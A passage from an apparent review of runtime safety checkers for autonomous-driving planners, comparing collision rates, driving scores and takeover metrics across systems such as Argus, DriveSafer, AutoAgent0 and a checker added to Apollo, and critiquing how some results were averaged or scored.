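| With the checker, using cameras | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| With the checker, using true positions | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The checker roughly halved collisions. The cars also got further along their routes, so the reduction did not come from standing still. Better perception helped less than one might expect. Even with true positions, about four collisions per kilometre remained, so most of these failures have other causes, such as road users who do not move as predicted. True positions did eliminate stop-signal violations for all three planners, so those violations had come from perception errors alone. Wang and colleagues offer a formal guarantee, but it assumes accurate perception and dynamics and covers only the hazards they defined.

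*Argus* reports a 150% improvement in driving score. That figure is the average of a 54% gain on Bench2Drive and a 247% gain on 20 long routes, where the planners scored below 1 out of 100 alone and no more than 2.1 with the camera-based checker. The fallback's speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², more than twice what an ordinary car can manage, so its settings would have to change before road use.

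Wang and colleagues report an F₃ score of 0.899 for the accuracy of takeovers. The score combines the share of violations that a takeover preceded with the share of takeovers that were necessary, and it weights the first much more heavily. It is therefore a poor measure of false alarms. If the checker anticipated every violation, it could reach 0.899 even if 53% of its takeovers were needless.

*DriveSafer* (2026) uses a map to replace paths that leave the road. On NAVSIM, which scores planned paths on real recordings without moving the car, it cut the number of scenes with a score of zero from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. Glare does not affect a map, but the car still has to locate itself on it. *DriveSafer* also trained the planner with penalties for unsafe paths, so the reduction cannot all be attributed to the map check. The runtime in *AutoAgent0* (2026) works with existing planners without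 retraining them. Its evaluation on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of rare situations, measures whether the car gets moving again as well as whether it stays safe.

A runtime checker can also improve a modular stack. Wang and colleagues measured an average improvement of 114% when they added theirs to Apollo, an open-source modular system.
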